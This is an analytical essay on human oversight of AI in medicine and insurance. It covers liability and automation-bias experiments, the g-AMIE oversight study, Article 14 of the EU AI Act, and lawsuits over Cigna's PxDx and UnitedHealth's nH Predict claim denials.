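Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran the first of these experiments in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. They analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks or had other problems, such as taking the survey twice.

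Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, making four versions of the story, and the treatment harmed the patient in all of them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

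Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany. They recruited members of the public in both countries and asked them to imagine being jurors. They also recruited doctors from four German academic hospitals and asked them to imagine being medical experts, because German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. They told everyone to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. Of the 4,961 participants, the team included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in the analysis.

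The results are easier to follow when arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

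(The 2026 paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

In 2020 the average rating was 1.22 points higher when the doctor's dose matched the AI's advice, whichever dose that was, but only 0.68 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. These results counted against the theory that malpractice law would stop doctors from following unusual AI advice. Under that theory, a doctor who rejected such advice and gave the standard dose should have been safest, but she scored lower (4.55) than one who followed it (5.09).

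Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the US findings held up. The pattern did, but the effect of the AI's agreement shrank to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Part of the drop may come from changes in how the researchers recruited people, so the drop is weak evidence that Americans have become less impressed by AI.

Both teams emphasise that participants judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Among US adults in 2023, the average rating was 4.74 for rejecting it and 5.45 for accepting it, with lower ratings being harsher. But a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave five times that dose, so the gap reflects the unusual treatment as well as the disagreement with the AI.

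The first two rows matter most to a cautious doctor, because they compare giving the standard dose with and without the AI's support. Both groups of laypeople rated the doctor somewhat lower when she gave that dose against the AI's advice. The German doctors rated her only 0.24 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of that size. Their ratings were clearly lower only when she gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice.

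Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice were statistically equivalent in all three samples. The test was loose, because it counted results as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. For the US adults, that threshold was about 0.8 points, nearly twice the effect of the AI's agreement.

### Radiologists who missed what the AI had flagged

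The case of the patient with the nodule is closer to a second group of experiments, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein with more than 1,300 participants. Participants tended to see a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Bernstein warned that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without any AI.

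Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if they learned the AI's error rates. This makes sense, because an alert often sounds more damning than it is. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 head scans show bleeding in the brain, and the software flags 90 per cent of those scans and 10 per cent of the others. It will raise 27 correct alerts and 97 false ones. Nearly four alerts in five will be wrong, and a radiologist who followed them all would serve her patients badly. A juror who hears only that the computer found the bleed and the doctor dismissed it doesn't know how often such alerts are wrong.

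A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 participants a hypothetical malpractice case. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, but only 53 per cent did when she had read it twice, although she reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. If the researchers split the participants evenly, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 11 points either way. The second reading may have persuaded people that she had thought for herself, but it also takes time that a hospital may have bought the software to save.

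Some radiologists already worry about overruling AI. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with software that detects bleeding in the brain. Only 2 trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, but 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, and one respondent wrote that it could "frame" them.

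### A doctor who overrules the software for good reasons

These studies don't show how a court would treat a doctor who had good reasons for her decision, because none of the comparisons they report varied the doctor's reasons. Suppose the nodule with the 87 per cent score has not changed in four years and has the dense calcium typical of an old scar, so the doctor advises another scan in six months instead of a biopsy. If she is wrong and the patient sues, the jury will see the score, but it will also see the earlier scans and hear an expert explain why most radiologists would have done the same.

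Real jurors also hear opposing experts and discuss the case with each other, whereas the participants in the experiments read a short text and answered alone. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The German doctors came from university hospitals and may have had less experience of giving evidence than court-appointed experts. Tacconelli and colleagues tested only one story, about a drug dose, and dropped nearly half of their US participants, as their rules required. Even the least popular decision in their study averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so one cannot infer that most jurors would have found against the doctor.

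All the experiments also begin after the patient has suffered harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on both how likely harm is and how likely she is to be held liable for it. Suppose following bad advice would harm 10 patients in 100, and 30 per cent of those patients would win a lawsuit. Overruling the advice would harm 2 in 100, half of whom would win. The doctor would lose three cases per 100 patients by following the advice and one by overruling it. A doctor with strong evidence that the software is wrong should therefore usually overrule it, even if she cares only about avoiding lawsuits.

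The greater danger is in doubtful cases, where a nervous doctor can protect herself by ordering a biopsy for every high score. Her patients would then bear the risk of procedures she did not think they needed.

Medical Economics advises doctors to record when an AI tool has informed their thinking and, if they disagree with it, to say why. For the scarred nodule, a useful note would include the tool's score and software version, the doctor's own reading, the comparison with the earlier scans, what she told the patient and the date of the next scan. She needs to write it that day, because a jury may not believe reasons that first appear after the diagnosis.

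## Checking a machine's answer last compared with setting its task first

Writing down her reasons protects a doctor only if she had reasons of her own before she agreed or disagreed with the software. Experiments suggest that such reasons are hard to form once the software has shown her a wrong answer.

### Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made all of them correct for the first 10 scans, to build trust, and 12 of them wrong for the other 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, gives the results:

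| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. This comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below what people managed with no help.

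Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The mammography experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

Checkers can also miss what the software fails to flag. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that readers may treat an unmarked scan as already cleared.

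People may be no better at resisting bad advice from a colleague. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers labelled the same wrong advice as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Wrong advice from language models

Training does not seem to be a complete answer. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group saw the model's normal suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

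Some of the agreement with a wrong suggestion is coincidence, because a doctor may reach the same wrong diagnosis without help. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They ran an AI assistant in every consultation and decided at random whether the doctor would see its suggestions on the screen.

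When the machine's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who couldn't. Seeing the suggestion may therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and that difference could be due to chance (P = .09).

Doctors also included the correct diagnosis in their top three more often with the assistant, in 74.6 per cent of consultations compared with 62.3 per cent without it. However, the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

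### Whether explanations expose errors

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) tested whether the form of an explanation affects diagnostic accuracy. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different form: a diagnosis alone, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

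| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points separating those two groups. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the model's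 accuracy, but they found no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

The list of five options was clearly the worst at exposing errors, although it resembles the good medical practice of considering several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors don't look for a sixth option.

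*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, however, reports that showing physicians a model's chain of thought did not reduce the effect of its biased answers on them. The estimates are very imprecise, so the result mainly shows that seeing the reasoning isn't guaranteed to help.

Citations may be even more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers of 46 physicians before and after they saw a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 92 per cent of the time without a citation but only 35 per cent with one.

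A supporting citation was associated with a gain of 43 points in the first situation and a loss of 57 in the second. On those figures, citations improve the final answers only if the first situation is at least a third more common than the second. Nobody seems to have assigned the citations at random, so the supported answers may have been more convincing for other reasons too. Still, looking up a citation shows a lawyer that a case was invented, but it will probably reassure a doctor when a real article appears to support a wrong diagnosis.

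Explanations can also change very little. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that suggests changes to hospital shifts. Nurses and planners liked its explanations but were not significantly more likely to accept its advice, and they frequently misread its displays of uncertainty. Such misreading is a problem for one popular remedy, showing users the probability of each output, which Dratsch suggested in comments published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

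On this evidence, explanations are more reliable at making advice persuasive than at exposing its errors. Explanations that the reader can easily check are probably an exception. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone, but could increase it otherwise. If a program's explanation for its diagnosis is a fracture in the sixth rib, a radiologist can look at that rib, but if the explanation is that the overall pattern is typical of lymphoma, she has to make the diagnosis again to check it.

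### When review adds more errors than it removes

A checker can fail to catch a wrong answer, but she can also change a right one. A simple model includes both. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of the machine's right answers that she wrongly changes. Then:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

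The first part is the errors she missed and the second is the errors she added. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose *d* is 50 per cent and *f* is 2 per cent. A machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 50 of them but makes 18 of the 900 right answers wrong, which leaves 68 errors, or 6.8 per cent. If a better machine makes 20 errors, she corrects 10 but makes about 20 of the 980 right answers wrong, so the error rate rises from 2 to 2.96 per cent.

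Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), which with these values is about 3.8 per cent.

The model assumes that all errors are equally serious, that a reviewer who catches a wrong answer always corrects it, and that *d* and *f* stay the same however good the machine is. None of these assumptions is quite true. A reviewer who introduces a few harmless errors but catches one fatal dose is well worth having. On the other hand, people who rarely see an error probably look less carefully, so *d* may fall as the machine improves.

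The study of 46 physicians gives a rough guess at the real values. The physicians were right 70.8 per cent of the time on their own, and kept a right answer against wrong advice 64.6 per cent of the time. Multiplying these suggests that they would catch about 46 per cent of the model's errors. They were wrong on their own 29.2 per cent of the time, and in 35.7 per cent of those cases they did not adopt the model's right answer, so they would spoil about 10 per cent of its right answers. With those values, review would help only if the model was wrong more than about 19 per cent of the time. The 46 and 10 per cent estimates are both probably too high, because they assume that the questions the model gets wrong are no harder for doctors than the rest. But they suggest that an *f* of 2 per cent may be optimistic.

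A person can lose a machine's accuracy in other ways. In a randomised trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent, and those without scored 74 per cent. The doctors with access consulted the model as they pleased instead of reviewing a finished answer, so the trial doesn't measure *f* directly.

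Those who set the machine's task can improve on these results by choosing which cases the reviewer sees, even if she gets no better at checking. Suppose the machine with the 2 per cent error rate is wrong in 11 per cent of the hardest tenth of cases and 1 per cent of the rest. If she checks only the hardest tenth, the overall error rate falls to about 1.6 per cent, for a tenth of the work. This works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are hard.

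A Swedish breast-screening trial did something similar with real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored each one for risk, and the score decided whether one radiologist or two read it. Sánchez reports on 105,934 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with the software. The trial covered only one programme and one system and didn't measure deaths, but it is much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments. It suggests that planned reliance on software that is usually right can work well.

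### An AI that may not give advice

Google researchers tested a tighter combination of limits and review in a simulated clinic. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat but may not give them individualised medical advice. The ban covers any diagnosis and any tailored recommendation about tests, treatment or lifestyle. A second AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, in up to three attempts. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities at that point.

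After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. Before the patient receives any diagnosis, a physician reads the note alongside the full transcript, edits whatever she wants, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The study used 60 invented scenarios. An actor played each one three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 people, who worked under the same ban as g-AMIE. Another 20 physicians, all more experienced, then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had written them. Independent physicians rated the results.

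| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct (scored by an AI) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Diagnoses improved by the reviewer's edits | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The researchers warn that this may be partly regression to the mean, since a very good note has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers also had no training for the task, and they may have shortened notes for reasons that the raters didn't share. But the formula predicts this pattern for a reviewer whose judgement is no better than the machine's.

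The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented, because they could compare the note with the transcript. The researchers also found a note that left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then used the absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. Anyone who reads the transcript can catch that error, but a question that g-AMIE never asked is much harder to notice. The system covered 64.2 per cent of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group, but the physician still had to spot the gaps herself.

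Reviewing a case took about 40 per cent less physician time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but this comparison is rough because it is between separate experiments. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than the human groups' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were longer. They found the work demanding.

The simulation has other limits. Actors playing patients typed their symptoms, and no real patient acted on the advice. The human groups were unused to interviewing patients without giving any advice, and doctors especially learn to link their questions to a diagnosis, so the study probably underestimates their ability. One rater decided whether each interview had broken the ban on advice. Three people who judged earlier conversations on the same point agreed only 80 per cent of the time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

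The ban seems to have worked better than the review. It stopped nearly all individual advice from reaching patients until a physician had authorised it, and it did not depend on the physician noticing anything. Whether the authorised advice was right depended mostly on the quality of the draft.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's work saw its proposed diagnosis from the start. They could instead have read the transcript and written down their own diagnosis before opening the note. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people over-relied on an AI less when they were asked to decide before seeing its recommendation.

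Consulting the machine last can make its advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came later. This may be because people who have committed to an answer resist good advice as well as bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

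The better order probably depends on what the review is for. If a hospital mainly wants accurate answers from a system that is better than its doctors, showing them the system's answer early may be best. If it needs someone who can catch the system's mistakes and vouch for the result, that person should decide first, even though this takes longer. Dratsch also told RSNA that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions, and writing down a first opinion seems more likely to create that feeling than clicking "approve".

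A written first opinion also helps a hospital estimate *d* and *f* for its own staff. Once the hospital learns the correct diagnoses, it can compare them with the doctor's first answers, the machine's answers and the final answers on file. If a patient asks or sues, the doctor can also use her written opinion to show which of her reasons came before the software's.

### What people can do at the start and at the end

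| | Start of the workflow | End of the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Results from thousands of past cases, nothing about the next person | The person's own file, few clues to how often the machine errs |
| Time | Weeks or months | Often minutes or seconds |
| Errors within reach | Patterns, such as poor results for one group | Oddities, such as an invented symptom |
| Cost | High at first, then low for each case | About the same for every case |
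| Explaining one case later | Why the organisation relied on the machine | Why the checker accepted this answer, if she recorded it |

People who check results one at a time have little chance of seeing a pattern. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning program before anyone had tested it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the program caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Doctors might have noticed the false alarms, but because they saw one patient at a time, they could hardly have counted the cases it missed.

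Another program selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program passed over many of them. A nurse who checked one patient's score would have found nothing wrong, because the score predicted costs accurately and the mistake was in choosing cost as the target. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, the proportion of Black patients selected for extra care rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

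Testers cannot anticipate everything in the next patient's file. They can show that a program works less well in people with scarred lungs and set a rule that sends those scans to a radiologist, but they won't know that a particular patient's earlier scans are at another hospital.

Time pressure weakens checking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. Both approaches depend on someone having found out at the start of the workflow where the AI is weak. The workshops did not measure how many errors each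 approach catches.

The costs depend heavily on the number of cases. Suppose that testing a system costs £100,000 and a two-minute check costs £2. An organisation with 100,000 cases a year would spend £200,000 on checking them all, twice the cost of the tests. A small practice with 1,000 cases would spend only £2,000 on checks. It will therefore tend to rely on the developer's tests and checks by its own staff, though the tests may not suit its patients. Large organisations are tempted to drop individual checks or to inspect only a sample after the results have taken effect.

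A professional who only sets the machine's task can give a client a general explanation of how the model works, but little else. Only someone who has examined the client's case can give a professional justification for her result. They can do this after the result takes effect, such as when she complains, if the organisation has kept the inputs, the output and the software version, but by then she may already have been harmed.

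Many organisations will need both kinds of oversight, and a way for one to inform the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people look at combined results, often over days or weeks, and change the system or the way staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist spots wrong results at the end of the workflow, a safety officer finds that they form a pattern, and a committee uses that evidence to set a new limit at the start, restricting the software to certain groups of patients.

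Gaube and colleagues also ask whether a person with an oversight role receives the relevant information, can notice the warning signs in it and will interpret them correctly. They then ask whether she has the authority and skill to intervene, and whether there is an intervention that would work in the time available. When they applied these questions to an AI hiring system, they found that two people shared the oversight and might each leave it to the other. The framework is useful for finding gaps like this on paper, but they have not yet shown that organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

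### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

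These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they had been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Article 14 mainly regulates the start of the workflow, but much of its purpose is to make checking at the end possible. This is sensible, since a checker who can't see the relevant information or reverse the result provides no real check. The reference to automation bias is less convincing as a safeguard, because the 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training presumably knew about the problem and still did worse when the advice was wrong. The Article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could give a trained employee a well-designed screen and full authority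 to overrule its credit scores, and still not know what share of the wrong ones she catches.

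## Insurers and lenders whose staff approve what a score decided

An employee can approve thousands of a machine's refusals without deciding any of them herself. This matters legally because some insurers promise customers that a doctor will decide, and European law gives people extra rights when a machine decides alone. Two American lawsuits and two judgments of the European Union's highest court concern how much a person must do before a decision counts as hers. Patients and borrowers are usually more concerned with what would have changed the decision.

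### Batches of denials at Cigna

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A Cigna medical director had signed the denial letter. The American news organisation ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, found that the same director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

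Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, lists tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna will pay for each. Software compares every claim it receives with the list and can approve those that match. It sends the others to a medical director for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said signing 50 took ten seconds.

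According to internal documents that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. It also disputed that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

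Anyone with the PxDx list can explain a denial in one sentence, by saying that Cigna does not pay for that test for the diagnosis on the claim. But the denials seem to have lacked a professional justification, because according to the former doctors, nobody had considered whether the patient needed the test.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who built the system, defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. His defence has some merit if doctors drew up the list carefully, because they had then already exercised medical judgement, and a second doctor may add little to an obvious case. But Cigna could then have written the exclusions into its plans, where customers would see them before they needed a test. The plans instead promised that a medical director would decide.

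Cost helps to explain why Cigna wanted doctors to sign denials without reviewing the claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list of procedures whose denials doctors signed in batches. It estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, less than a proper review would have cost. Requiring a doctor's review had in effect protected patients with small claims by making those claims expensive to refuse, and batch signing removed that protection.

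Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and 285,000 denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Van Terheyden did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The reason was poor, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test, but it was specific enough to challenge. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

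### The "pushes the button" ruling

Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case and denied the rest (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). When ruling on such a request, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The 1.2-second figure in the ruling is therefore an allegation that no court has found to be correct.

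Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because medical directors did issue the denials. Even assuming that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential reading of its own plans, Drozd held that it could not reasonably read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

Drozd ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over Cigna's use of PxDx because he found it had not reviewed their claims. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial, listing the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. The three had no such letter on file and no other evidence that PxDx had reviewed their claims. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

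A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, but he said he learned about the algorithm only from ProPublica's article. A letter like this can give a patient's doctor enough information to correct a wrong diagnosis code, but the patient may still not know that the insurer's doctor signed it without reading his file.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that it had broken ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The second denial probably matters less than it seems, because if a doctor has to decide, signing the output of a simple list is no better than signing the output of a neural network.

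The case is still far from a verdict. In August, the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh as the only named plaintiffs. The two sides reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and that a separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the request, and the plaintiffs have until March to reply.

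### Predicted nursing-home stays at UnitedHealth

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, software that the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth used to predict how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. Both patients had private plans under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The families allege that the company used the software's predictions to cut off payment for care in nursing facilities, against the judgement of the patients' doctors.

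The dispute is partly about whether the program decided anything. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the company does not use the program to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). No court has ruled on this question, which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left for later in the case (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

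The families' main surviving claims are for breach of contract. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the families say artificial intelligence made them instead. A federal Medicare statute displaced several of their other claims.

Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which she said confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a serious reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the program caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong. The company might have changed its policies, staff or targets at the same time.

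In March 2026 Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also identify the members of its AI Review Board and produce the board's records on the program. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program, because she did not think they were relevant to a contract claim. That limit seems right for the question of who decided, although it will make it harder for the families to show that a particular prediction was bad.

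The most revealing documents may be those on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the care coordinators who recommend how long care should last. Suppose a coordinator has an hour for each patient, but her manager marks her down whenever a stay runs more than a day past the prediction. She would have far more time than Cigna's doctors allegedly took, but the program's prediction could still determine the outcome of nearly every case. The order does not establish that UnitedHealth did this.

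At a hearing on 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The families have not yet won permission to represent other patients.

### How much review state law requires

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician or health professional "who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may refuse a claim on those grounds. The provision does not set a minimum review time or list the records the reviewer must read.

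Drozd reasoned that, if the allegations are true, the algorithm denied the claims, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each cannot even supervise it. He did not need a precise standard to reach that conclusion, and his ruling leaves open how he would judge a doctor who spent two minutes on each file and agreed with the software every time.

California has since gone further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Software may not itself refuse care as medically unnecessary, and a clinician who does must consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. This is a better rule than a minimum review time, which a doctor could satisfy by waiting. But an insurer can still record that a doctor considered the history even if she only scrolled past it.

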